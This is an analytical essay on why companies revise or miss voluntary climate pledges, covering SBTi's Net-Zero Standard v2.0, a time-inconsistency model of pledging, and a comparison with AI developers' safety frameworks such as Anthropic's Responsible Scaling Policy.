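SBTi's criteria have changed several times. When the campaign began in 2019, most approved targets aimed to limit warming to 2°C or "well below" it. SBTi then moved towards 1.5°C, added the net zero standard in 2021 and introduced separate targets for companies with large emissions from land. At least five companies in its survey complained about this, and one said it felt as if the rules were changing during the game.

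The next revision began with a dispute in April 2024, when SBTi's board issued a statement in favour of letting companies use environmental certificates, including carbon credits, towards their scope 3 targets. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Board's statement on carbon credits is not grounded in science* objected that companies would have little reason to change their business if they could meet these targets by buying certificates. After two public consultations, SBTi published version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard on 11 June 2026. It did not allow companies to meet targets with offsets.

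SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026) and Hans and Mooldijk (2026), in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, a critique from the NewClimate Institute, together show a standard that became tighter in some places and looser in others:

| Subject | Rule in version 2.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2 | Separate targets, each covering all emissions in the scope | Tighter |
| Management | Approval at the highest level and a transition plan | Tighter |
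| Emissions data | Third-party assurance for larger companies | Tighter |
| Results | Assessment at the end of each five-year cycle | Tighter |
| Net zero target | Optional | Looser |
| Long-term scope 3 target | Optional | Looser |
| Use of sold products | Companies may exclude these emissions in limited cases | Looser |
| Duty to deliver | Companies pursue targets on a "best-efforts basis" | Looser |

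The end-of-cycle assessment is probably the most valuable addition. Before version 2.0, SBTi judged only whether a target was ambitious enough and left companies to report their own progress. Under version 2.0, a company must report how far it got and what stood in its way, and larger companies must have a third party check the figures. If SBTi enforces this, it will be much harder for a company to quietly drop a target and stay on the list. The first assessments are some years away, since SBTi will only start validating targets under the new version in early 2027. Companies can also set new targets under the old version until 31 January 2028.

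Making the net zero target optional has a limited practical effect, because companies could already set only near-term targets under SBTi's separate criteria. SBTi (2026) counted 9,764 companies with validated targets at the end of 2025, and 76% of them had only near-term ones. The change is still notable for a document called a net zero standard. SBTi's overview page says that companies "can choose" to set a net zero target, but its list of main changes omits this one.

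The "best-efforts" wording matters more for pledges that companies have already made. Watson (2026), SBTi's head of corporate standards, explains in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* that companies must use all available means to cut emissions and address any obstacles. Companies with existing targets, Watson adds, can benefit from the new basis "right away". A company that promised in 2021 to cut its emissions by 42% can therefore now treat this as a promise to try, under a condition added later by the same body that validated the pledge.

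In SBTi's defence, outsiders would learn more from an honest account of failed efforts than from a firm promise that nobody follows up. SBTi also wants companies that miss their targets to set new ones and stay in the system, when they might otherwise leave as Air New Zealand did. But if SBTi judges effort so leniently that a company can blame a slow electricity grid or an expensive fuel and keep its status, outsiders will learn little from a validated target about what the company is going to do.

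SBTi also made a concession on electricity. Earlier drafts would have required large electricity users to phase in hourly matching of their consumption with clean power. The final version only requires them to report how much they match, with optional recognition from 50% upwards. Hans and Mooldijk call this a missed opportunity. They also worry that companies now have so many ways to set a target that outsiders will not be able to tell a demanding one from one that barely qualifies.

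### The case for taking targets seriously

Most companies, however, have not retreated from their targets. In the PwC review, nearly 85% of firms had kept or strengthened theirs. The number of companies with SBTi-validated targets also rose by 40% in 2025, from 6,954 to 9,764, and the number with validated net zero targets rose by 61%. Even the highest plausible number of removals is small compared with these totals.

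However, growth in the number of participating companies is weak evidence that companies keep their promises, because new companies can offset those that leave. Roughly half of the companies added in 2025 were small businesses or financial institutions. SBTi offers small businesses a simpler route, in which they set numerical targets for scope 1 and 2 emissions but promise only to measure and reduce scope 3 emissions.

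The 85% in the PwC review and the 39% who slipped in 2020 are also compatible. The PwC review covered current targets, most of them still years from their deadlines, when a company can easily keep a target on its website. Jiang and colleagues looked at targets that had reached their deadline. Together, the two figures suggest that companies rarely retreat openly and that much of the slippage happens late or out of sight.

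A better argument for targets comes from the 633 companies that met theirs. Only 12 of them issued a press release about it, and the media covered only 48. If companies cared only about publicity, so many probably would not have met their targets and recorded the result in a questionnaire that few people read. Some of those targets were easy, but probably not all of them.

It is less clear whether targets make companies cut emissions faster. When SBTi announced the compliance policy, it wrote that companies with science-based targets "cut more emissions and cut them faster" than others, but it gave no figures. SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* cites a survey in which 86% of companies with targets reported a positive effect on their pace of decarbonisation, but these companies had chosen to set targets and had an interest in that choice looking worthwhile. Jiang and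 colleagues cite several studies that found many companies behind schedule on their longer-term targets.

Even a real difference in emissions would not prove that targets work, because of *selection*. Companies that set targets differ from those that do not, as the better environmental records of the 2020 group show. A company whose managers care about emissions is likely both to set a target and to cut emissions, and it might have made the same cuts without the target. A fair test would match companies that had been cutting emissions at the same pace before some of them set targets, then follow both groups. This would still not account for differences in managers' intentions, but it would be far more informative than asking companies whether their own targets work.

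## Why companies revise or miss their pledges

About four in ten of the companies with 2020 climate targets slipped, but their CDP answers do not show why. Possible explanations are that managers never expected to keep the pledge, that they tried and could not, or that changing it was the right decision.

### Rewards now, costs later

A company earns goodwill when it announces a pledge, but most of the cost comes later, when it already has the goodwill. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best plan to announce is no longer the best plan to carry out, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

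*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a government that does not want houses on a flood plain. People would stay away if they believed the government would never build flood defences there. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for dams and levees.

In their two-period version, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and the public responds with decisions x₁ and x₂. The government wants to maximise S, a measure of how well society does, which depends on all four. Because the public looks ahead, x₁ depends on π₂ as well as π₁. Writing X₁ and X₂ for the public's response rules, the best π₂ satisfies

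∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The last term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do beforehand. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ leaves this term out, because people have already chosen x₁ by then.

For a corporate pledge, x₁ is the public's response to the announcement and π₂ is whether the company delivers. The problem arises because nothing makes later decision-makers take account of how expectations about them affected earlier choices. It can arise even when managers are not short-sighted, and Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymaker considers the whole future.

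Companies do gain from announcing targets, but only modestly. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), an early version of the study of 2020 targets, estimates gains of 1.3% in the tone of environmental news coverage and of 2.1% and 3.9% in the two environmental ratings.

Shareholders react differently to announcements. The study of 2020 targets found no share price response, but it covered only 90 companies in that test. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 2,417 announcements from 2006 to 2023 and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.235% over five days, after adjusting for wider market movements. Prices fell further when the company had outside assurance of its emissions figures or a long record of disclosing them. Companies with larger share price falls went on to cut their emissions more,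 relative to their size. Investors seem to expect credible pledges to cost money, and seem fairly good at telling which pledges are credible.

### A model of one pledge

A small model with invented numbers shows how these incentives can lead a company to announce a pledge it will not keep. Announcing the pledge earns the company A = 10 now. Keeping it costs C = 100 at the deadline, T = 10 years later. If the company misses the deadline, outsiders notice with probability q and the company then loses L = 200, so the expected loss from a miss is qL.

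The company can also rewrite the pledge before the deadline, for a penalty of R = 4. The penalty is low because rewriting seems easy. Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* describes companies placing revisions deep in reports or web pages, with negligible risk of a public challenge. Climate Action 100+'s *What GHG Target Regressions in the U.S. Mean for Investors* finds that many American companies quietly leave targets out of their latest disclosures.

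If any rewrite of the pledge would come just before the deadline, all three costs fall at about the same time. The company then keeps the pledge only if C is lower than both qL and R.

The media covered 3 of the 88 companies that missed their 2020 targets. If q is 3/88, qL is about 7. Keeping the pledge costs 100, missing it costs 7 and rewriting it costs 4, so the company rewrites it. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a cost ten years away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its full size, so rewriting costs 1.4 in today's terms. Announcing the pledge is therefore worth 10 − 1.4 = 8.6.

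If outsiders notice 90% of misses, missing the deadline becomes the worst option, at a cost of 180. But the company can still rewrite the pledge at a cost of 4, so the extra scrutiny doesn't change its choice. If R also rises to 150, keeping the pledge becomes the least costly option. But keeping it costs 35 in today's terms, more than the 10 the company gains from announcing it, so the company doesn't make the pledge.

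| Situation | Keep (C) | Miss (qL) | Rewrite (R) | Value of announcing | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few misses noticed | 100 | 7 | 4 | +8.6 | Announces, then rewrites |
| Most misses noticed | 100 | 180 | 4 | +8.6 | Announces, then rewrites |
| Most misses noticed, rewriting costly | 100 | 180 | 150 | −24.9 | Makes no pledge |
| The same, with a cheaper target | 20 | 180 | 150 | +3.0 | Announces and delivers |

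No penalty can make the company with C = 100 both pledge and deliver. It would deliver only if every way of avoiding delivery cost more than 100, but it won't pledge if the cheapest of these costs more than about 29. The company with the cheaper target would also rewrite its pledge if rewriting cost only 4, but strict enforcement makes it deliver. Enforcement should therefore lead companies to make fewer pledges and keep a larger share of them.

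A more distant deadline weakens this deterrent. A cost of 100 due in 25 years counts for only about 7 today, so the first company would find it worthwhile to pledge even under strict enforcement. Its managers in year 25 would face the full 100.

The model also assumes that outsiders reward every announcement. If they expected the company to rewrite its pledge, they would not reward the announcement, and the company whose target is cheaper to meet would benefit from making its pledge hard to change. Kydland and Prescott's argument for binding rules has the same logic.

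The result depends little on q. Media coverage is a narrow measure of whether anyone noticed, since 26 of the 88 companies acknowledged the failure in their own reports. If q were 26/88, the expected loss from missing the deadline would be 59, and the company would still rewrite its pledge. R matters far more, but the 2020 study did not measure it. L = 200 is probably too high, because the study found no significant penalty for failure.

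Some evidence suggests that scrutiny helps companies keep their pledges. Jiang and colleagues found that companies whose greenhouse gas emissions got more media coverage met more of their 2020 targets and had fewer targets disappear. But these companies may also differ in other ways, such as size, that could explain the result.

L and q are both high for financial targets. The accounting research that Jiang and colleagues cite links missed earnings targets to lower share prices, smaller bonuses and dismissed chief executives. Managers manipulate reported earnings to avoid these penalties, which resembles a company changing how it measures its emissions.

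The model is too pessimistic about the 633 companies that met their 2020 targets. With R = 4, a company delivers only if doing so costs less than 4. Many of those targets may have cost less than that once the company counted lower energy bills or better preparation for future rules. Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that news about proposed American climate disclosure rules hurt share prices less at companies that already had targets. Some managers may also have wanted to keep their word, which the model leaves out.

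### Executives who leave before the deadline

A chief executive can benefit from making a pledge and leave a successor to fulfil it. In IMD's *Navigating the changes as investors rethink climate targets*, the finance professor Karl Schmedders notes that chief executives of the world's largest companies serve for an average of five to seven years. Most of those who promise net zero by 2050 will therefore leave before they have to deliver it.

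This explanation works best for very distant pledges, which are a minority. Kacperczyk (2025) found in *Decarbonization Commitments* that close to half of corporate pledges had a target date less than eight years away, and only 9% had a date of 2050 or later. Many of the executives who make shorter-term pledges will still be in office when the main spending decisions come up.

Leadership turnover can explain at most part of BP's retreat from its oil and gas production target. Under Bernard Looney, the company promised in 2020 to cut production by 40% by 2030. BP reduced the target to 25% in early 2023 and had abandoned it by October 2024, according to the Irish Times' *Weakening corporate climate pledges is a symptom of waning momentum* (2025). Looney's departure in September 2023 might help explain why BP abandoned the target, but he was still in charge when the company first weakened it.

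The closest statistical evidence concerns executives who fear for their jobs. Cornelli, Erdem and Zakrajšek (2024), in *CEO turnover risk and firm environmental performance*, studied about 950 American companies between 2002 and 2019. They estimated each chief executive's yearly risk of being forced out from share returns, industry volatility, and the executive's age and time in office, among other things. A higher risk went with lower environmental scores, especially for innovation, where the benefits take longest to arrive. Emissions from purchased electricity and the value chain were also higher relative to sales, while direct emissions were unchanged.

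Cornelli and colleagues attribute this to a shift towards short-term results. Financial trouble could also explain it, since it might both put a chief executive's job at risk and lead the company to cut its environmental budget. Cornelli and colleagues did not test whether new chief executives drop their predecessors' pledges. Comparing the dates of revisions and appointments could test that.

One proposed remedy is to link executives' pay to environmental or social results. Cornelli and colleagues found that such pay only marginally offset the decline in environmental scores. Jiang and colleagues (2025), however, found that among companies whose share prices fell when they announced a target, only those with this kind of pay went on to cut emissions significantly relative to their size. The type of goal may explain part of the difference. Cornelli and colleagues cite research in which such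 schemes worked when the goals were numerical but had no effect when they were only qualitative.

In *Behind Schedule*, Aldy and colleagues (2023) expected a new generation of pledges that would link emissions cuts to executive pay or the company's cost of borrowing. In the model, these links would make missing a target more expensive, but they would make rewriting it more expensive only if the board could not change the pay terms at the same time.

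### Optimistic plans, missing technology and rivals

People tend to underestimate how much time and money their own projects will take, which psychologists call the *planning fallacy*. A company that makes this mistake can sincerely announce a target and later find it too hard to meet.

In *Emission Impossible*, a report for the business research group The Conference Board, Jones (2026) argues that companies based many climate targets on assumptions that are now in doubt. They expected cheaper capital, more supportive policy and slower growth in electricity demand. Only 24% of the sustainability executives in a recent poll were confident about most of their targets. But a mistaken forecast does not prove bias, since a careful forecaster in 2020 could also have missed the demand for AI computing.

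More ambitious 2020 targets were no more likely to fail than less ambitious ones. Over-optimism may still have contributed to the failures, because a company can misjudge how hard even a small cut will be.

Companies also blame suppliers and technology they do not control, as FedEx and Air New Zealand did with aviation fuel. The Trellis article *It’s time we all come to grips with today’s emissions-reduction reality* (2026) adds that government policy has not kept up with what companies' net zero targets require.

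In Jones's figures for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, companies with emissions targets did only slightly better on their own direct emissions (scope 1) than on those of their suppliers and customers (scope 3). Among companies with a scope 3 target, 62% reported flat or rising scope 3 emissions between 2021 and 2025. For scope 1, the figure was 58%. If lack of control were the main obstacle, the gap should be much larger. Only scope 2 was clearly better, at 40%, and companies can lower their reported scope 2 emissions by buying renewable electricity contracts or certificates. Flat emissions do not mean that a company will miss its target, but these figures suggest that having a cheap solution matters more than controlling the source.

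The executives' own answers support this. When asked what was likely to make their organisation adjust or delay a target, 55% chose cost or competing uses of capital, 45% chose changing regulatory or disclosure requirements, and 37% chose the readiness of technology. These categories overlap, because a technology that is "not ready" often works but costs too much.

Competition can make the cost of keeping a pledge harder to bear. A company pays for its own emissions cuts while everyone shares the benefit, so if its competitors do nothing, its costs may be higher than theirs. This explanation predicts that companies will loosen their pledges after their rivals do and cite competition as a reason. The largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance within weeks of each other, but they also faced the same change in American politics at that time, so the timing alone cannot show that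 they were following one another.

### Policies for display

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many policies and departments because society expects them to. These policies and departments bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. For example, a "No Smoking" sign helps protect an organisation from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces the ban. Organisations can *decouple* the policies they display from what they do, which lets them satisfy outsiders without disrupting daily work. A company that makes a pledge for this reason has achieved its purpose once the pledge is public.

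Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, studied organisations that face contradictory demands. He distinguished between their talk, decisions and products, and argued that an organisation can satisfy a different group with each.

One of his examples is a Swedish city that could afford only one large investment, although its voters wanted many. Before an election, leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a new school at the top and promised to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school next to last. The budget a month later included four other projects, and the city carried out one of them, a new town hall.

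Brunsson points out that this can happen without anyone being personally inconsistent, because different people can produce the talk and the action. At a company, the sustainability team might write a pledge in good faith while the finance team funds something else. Talk can also make contrary action easier by reassuring the people who would object to it. *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* describes the reverse, in which an organisation's actions compensate for its managers' ambitious talk by counteracting it.

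*Corporate Net Zero Targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) compared companies before and after they adopted long-term net zero targets, using companies without such targets as a comparison. It found little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts, or of broad changes in how companies managed climate issues. But its estimates were consistent with gradual cuts, and some of the more demanding management practices improved around the time of adoption. Display alone therefore doesn't explain the typical company's pledge well, though it may explain some companies' pledges.

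Decoupling also suggests that companies will be quieter about changes that make them look bad. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI safety frameworks, contrasts this with *structural secrecy*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way specialisation keeps any one part of an organisation from seeing the whole. Structural secrecy would also leave changes unreported, but there would be no reason to expect this to happen more often with unfavourable changes than with favourable ones.

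Companies issued press releases about their 2020 climate targets only when they met them, and most companies that missed their targets did not acknowledge it in their reports. Forgetfulness alone would not explain this pattern. But a company that tried hard and failed would also rather not publicize it, so the pattern is better evidence of how companies handle bad news than of whether they meant the pledge.

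### Revision as learning

A company may also revise a pledge because it learns that the target was badly chosen. It might discover that a technology works less well than expected, or that the same money would cut more emissions elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 version of their paper that missing a target can be the appropriate business decision, for instance after a shock like the pandemic or in an industry where emissions are hard to cut.

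Jones distinguishes three kinds of change to a target. In a *technical recalibration*, a company updates its baseline or method but keeps the same ambition. In a *feasibility reset*, it changes the target's date, scope or size because its original assumptions no longer hold. In a *strategic retreat*, it lowers or removes the target without a credible replacement. The first two can result from honest learning. For a feasibility reset, Jones asks the company to explain what changed, what remains in place and how it will fund the new plan.

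In the model, a company might expect keeping its pledge to cost 20 and later learn that it will cost 100. If rewriting the pledge costs 4, the company will rewrite it, just as a company that knew the true cost all along would. Making rewriting expensive would deter the company that knew, but it would also force the one that didn't to spend 100 on a promise it made in good faith.

A company can avoid much of this problem by stating in advance what would justify a change. Kydland and Prescott's rules can prescribe different actions in different circumstances, provided that everyone can observe which circumstances have arisen. Aldy and colleagues expected pledges to include force majeure clauses, which excuse a party when certain events beyond its control prevent it from delivering. An airline could, for example, make its target depend on a published figure for the supply of sustainable fuel.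 If the supply fell short, the airline could extend its deadline without breaking its pledge, and outsiders could check the reason. An excuse added only after a company falls behind is less convincing.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in what they predict about changes to pledges:

| Explanation | Direction | Timing | What the company says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | Mostly looser | After the goodwill, before the main costs | Little, or a vague reason |
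| Departing executives | Usually looser | Soon after a new chief executive arrives | A new strategy |
| Over-optimism | Smaller or later targets | When progress falls behind the plan | The task was harder than expected |
| Suppliers and technology | Looser where the company depends on others | When supply or technology falls short | A specific obstacle outsiders can check |
| Rivals | Looser | After competitors loosen or refuse to join | Competitive pressure |
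| Display | Looser in practice, with the wording often unchanged | When outsiders look closely | Much about additions, little about losses |
| Learning | Tighter or looser | When new information arrives | What the company learned and what replaces the target |

Whether companies loosen or tighten their targets does not settle why they changed them. Honest errors would lead to changes in both directions only if companies' first estimates were unbiased, and companies that were honest but too optimistic would mostly loosen their targets. A company seeking publicity might sometimes tighten a target, because a tougher target with a later date could earn it goodwill again. Finnair's switch to tougher, later targets could reflect either learning or a wish for publicity.

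The available counts do not settle why companies revise or miss their pledges. OneStop ESG's *PwC Finds 82% of Companies Hold or Accelerate Climate Targets* counts companies that left their targets unchanged together with companies that accelerated them. A count of companies that tightened a target before reaching it would be more informative, because those companies gave up a success they could soon have claimed.

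The timing of a revision also does little to distinguish time inconsistency from learning. Managers who learned that they were behind on a 2020 target might have dropped it for a good reason, or to avoid the embarrassment of missing it. In the model, the whole cost falls at the deadline, but real companies have to order equipment and sign contracts years earlier, so either motive could lead to an early revision.

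A company's explanation, when it gives one, is more useful. FedEx, for example, cited a fuel shortage that others in its industry could confirm. Silence is harder to interpret, because even a company with a good reason for missing its target may not want to draw attention to the miss.

The evidence rules out some simple versions of these explanations. Some companies change their behaviour after making pledges, so pledges are not all for display. Sometimes the same people who made a pledge revise it, as at BP in 2023, so executive departures cannot explain every revision. Companies have also made slow progress on their own direct emissions, which a lack of control over suppliers cannot explain.

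For most individual revisions, though, outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was time inconsistency, over-optimism or learning, because these differ in what managers expected when they made the pledge. A company's internal forecasts from that time would help to show which it was. If a company published those forecasts with its target, outsiders could much more easily check any later claim that it had learned something.

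## Whether the comparison with AI safety frameworks holds

The evidence on slipping comes mostly from climate and other environmental pledges. Applying it to AI developers takes an argument by analogy:

1. Companies tend to let voluntary pledges slip when keeping them is costly and rewriting them is cheap.
2. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, judge their own compliance and can edit the text, and the main promises are costly to honour while rivals advance.
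3. No difference between the two cases cancels the effect of these incentives.

If all three premises are true, AI safety frameworks should tend to slip in the same ways as other corporate pledges. Developers could still keep many of their promises, as most companies did with their 2020 climate targets.

### Whether cost and easy rewriting cause slips

Companies keep many voluntary pledges, so the fact that pledges are voluntary cannot explain which ones slip. McKenna (2022), a former Canadian environment minister, gives that as the reason emissions are still rising when so many companies have committed to net zero.

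The evidence that cost matters is indirect. Companies did best where they could buy a cheap solution, and executives most often named cost as a likely reason to change a target. But the more ambitious 2020 targets failed no more often than the others, perhaps because companies choose targets they can meet cheaply. The study of those targets did not measure what companies lose by rewriting a target, so it did not test the premise directly. The premise is probably true as a tendency.

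### Whether developers control their own frameworks

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of AI developers, against six requirements drawn from political theory. The voluntary commitments did worst, failing four of the six requirements, including accountability. Developers define what safety means, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results. Some observers thought Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy when it revised it in May 2025, but no outside body could demand a justification. The ratings are one analyst's judgment, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the company the same control.

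Developers may give up some of this control. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release.

Honouring a framework can be burdensome and, as with emissions cuts, rivals share the benefit even if they do nothing. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (February 2025), calls this a prisoner's dilemma. All developers would be better off if all of them were careful, but each can gain by being careless while the others are careful. OpenAI seems to see its position similarly. In October 2026, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among developers and for government measures that "shift incentives". The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing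 2.0' Problem* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described three industry proposals for pacing development to employees, and expected difficulty getting every leading developer to agree.

A defender of frameworks could answer that rewriting one has real consequences for a company. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under its earlier policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The company moved away from that commitment in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust and asked how far the company had broken its promises. Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He was frustrated that people had treated the old policy as a "sacred cow" and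 regarded any less binding version as dishonourable. He wrote that if he had expected this, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in the first place.

Rewriting a framework therefore hurts a company more than quietly dropping a climate target. Even so, the prospect of criticism did not stop Anthropic, which apparently still preferred rewriting this promise to keeping it. Karnofsky's remark about the first version also fits the model of incentives, in which a company promises less if it expects rewriting the promise to hurt it.

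### Triggers in place of dates

A capability threshold looks like one of Kydland and Prescott's conditional rules, but it lacks the visible trigger those rules need. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, and sometimes the developer is unsure too.

Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The main concern was that a model could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after considerable work, including a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

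In that case Anthropic acted before it had proof. Another developer could wait for proof and truthfully say that nothing had shown its model was over the threshold. Karnofsky felt that Anthropic's risk assessments had come under "distortive pressures" as it prepared for the next level. Triggers therefore make slipping more likely and hard to tell from an honest judgment.

### Months in place of decades

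A short wait should help developers keep their promises. OpenAI's promise about Critical models went untriggered for 32 months. In the model of incentives, a cost that far away counts for about 75% of its full size, compared with about 35% for a cost ten years away. A developer that realises how soon its promise will fall due should therefore think harder about what it is promising.

Leaders also have less time to pass their commitments on to a successor. Karnofsky is a partial exception, since he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and then led the revision of a policy it had adopted in 2023. But he had already helped develop the idea behind that policy with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

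Some safeguards, however, take years to build. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so heavily that the effect would be similar. A short wait makes developers less likely to slip on promises they can keep with a few months' work, but more likely to slip on those that need years.

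### A dozen closely watched developers

Outsiders can follow twelve frameworks much more closely than thousands of climate targets, but this scrutiny did not prevent companies from weakening their commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, grades the main developers in its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received the highest grade in the July edition, a C+, and that the institute found the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments.

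Some evidence suggests that prominent developers keep more of their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, drawn from eight commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies, mostly in 2023. Companies got credit for an indicator if public evidence up to the end of 2024 showed that they had satisfied it. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places.

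Those six companies attract the most scrutiny, but they work most directly on the models the commitments cover. The scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Scrutiny probably makes slipping somewhat less likely, mainly because an open breach would be embarrassing, but it does less to stop a developer from changing a promise before breaking it.

### No equivalent of the tonne

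Jiang and colleagues could check some abandoned climate targets because the companies still reported their emissions in tonnes. Nobody could do the same for a promise to keep a model's risk acceptably low, since there is no agreed unit for measuring dangerous abilities or the strength of a safeguard. Wang and colleagues had to devise their own indicators because the White House commitments were often too vague to score. *Scaling AI Safely*, an early assessment by the Federation of American Scientists, called Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks worthwhile but underspecified.

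A developer can also remove a number it once gave. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Zhu found that the next version compared the acceleration only with "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". The change removed the figure a reader could have used to argue that a model which doubled the pace of research had crossed the line. The lack of a unit makes slipping more likely, because a developer can loosen a promise without visibly lowering anything.

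### Developers who fear their own product

Several AI developers present safety as part of their purpose, whereas oil companies were not founded to make oil safe. Some senior staff at these developers also say openly that they are worried. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks developers may need to slow down as AI takes over more research and monitoring becomes less reliable. People who believe this have a reason to keep a safety promise even if nobody is checking.

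A written promise also helps employees who support it get their way inside a company. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) argues that even a sustainability commitment made for marketing can give employees at AI companies leverage. Karnofsky describes something similar at Anthropic, which wanted to stop users from bypassing its models' safeguards to get help with weapons. This required work from many teams with other priorities, and from the partners that serve its models. He believes the company would not have reached its current level of protection without something very much like the RSP. He has a stake in the matter, but his example is specific, and he is less positive about the policy's effect on security.

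Fear can also be a reason to loosen a promise. People who think their company is more careful than its rivals may conclude that pausing alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. Karnofsky holds a version of this view and writes that getting responsible developers to slow down alone was never part of the plan. Loosening the promise also helps the company commercially, so outsiders cannot easily tell which motive decided it. Sincere concern makes neglect less likely, but it offers little protection against competitive pressure and may add to it.

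### New laws

Under California's law, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year, explain each update in a changelog and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

These laws make it riskier for a developer to break a framework that is in force, but they add only paperwork to the process of changing it. Under the model of incentives, a company in that position rewrites its promise instead of breaking it. The laws should therefore make open breaches less likely but do little to stop developers from weakening their frameworks, and they may lead developers to write less ambitious ones.

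According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the American federal government kept to self-regulation in September 2026, when six companies signed a joint commitment on internal controls and independent audits.

Ordinary liability law might do more. Wildeford points out that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. Once most developers use a safeguard, a developer that drops it may struggle to defend itself after an accident. This would make it expensive to rewrite a promise, but only if rivals also keep that promise.

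The incentives to slip remain despite the six differences, but AI developers are likely to slip in different ways. Scrutiny and law discourage open breaches, while triggers and vague measures make promises easier to avoid. AI developers are therefore likely to miss fewer promises openly than companies with climate targets do, and to more often rewrite a promise or decide that it is not yet due.

### Other comparisons

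No published study seems to compare AI safety frameworks in detail with the record of dated climate pledges. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) covers a related subject, comparing greenwashing with companies' exaggerated claims about their use of AI. Its examples of greenwashing include sustainability pledges that leave a company's practices unchanged, but it focuses on marketing and does not examine safety frameworks.

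Wildeford offers a more hopeful analogy with early airlines, which voluntarily adopted safety practices through industry associations that later became the basis of federal regulation. On this view, a safety framework is a draft of a future rule, and developers should revise it as they learn what works. Karnofsky likewise says that one of the frameworks' original aims was to create a testbed for regulation.

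The aviation analogy depends on regulators adopting companies' good practices before the companies abandon them. Wildeford doubts there is time, since aviation had decades to develop its standards and AI is moving much faster. He also notes that an industry can learn from a disaster only if it is survivable. His example of backtracking is Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and withdrew the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

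### Six predictions

The evidence from other pledges leads to six predictions about AI safety frameworks. The table compares them with what one would expect if developers were mainly learning from experience, or if they were acting out of sincere concern about the risk.

| | If the comparison holds | If developers are learning | If sincere concern guides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers weaken more commitments than they strengthen | Changes go both ways, unless the first versions asked too much | Commitments tighten as models become more dangerous |
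| 2 | Developers announce weakenings less clearly than strengthenings | They explain both equally well | They explain both equally well |
| 3 | Developers loosen the costliest commitments first, before these bind | They loosen whatever proves ineffective | They keep costly commitments that reduce risk, and pause if necessary |
| 4 | Developers make commitments conditional on competitors | They do so if they learn that acting alone achieves little | They do so if they think careful developers must keep up |
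| 5 | Developers keep cheap or procedural promises | The same | The same |
| 6 | Slips carry little penalty | Justified changes carry little penalty | Staff protest or resign over unjustified changes |

Each prediction comes from what companies have done with other pledges, or from the incentives behind it. Companies tend to loosen pledges once they have gained goodwill from them, and they publicised their 2020 climate results only when the results were good. Loosening the most expensive promise saves the most, and loosening it early, as BP did almost eight years before its deadline, avoids an open breach. Companies also cite rivals as a reason to do less. They have no reason to abandon a promise that is easier to keep than to rewrite. On most measures, they suffered no detectable penalty for missing their 2020 targets.

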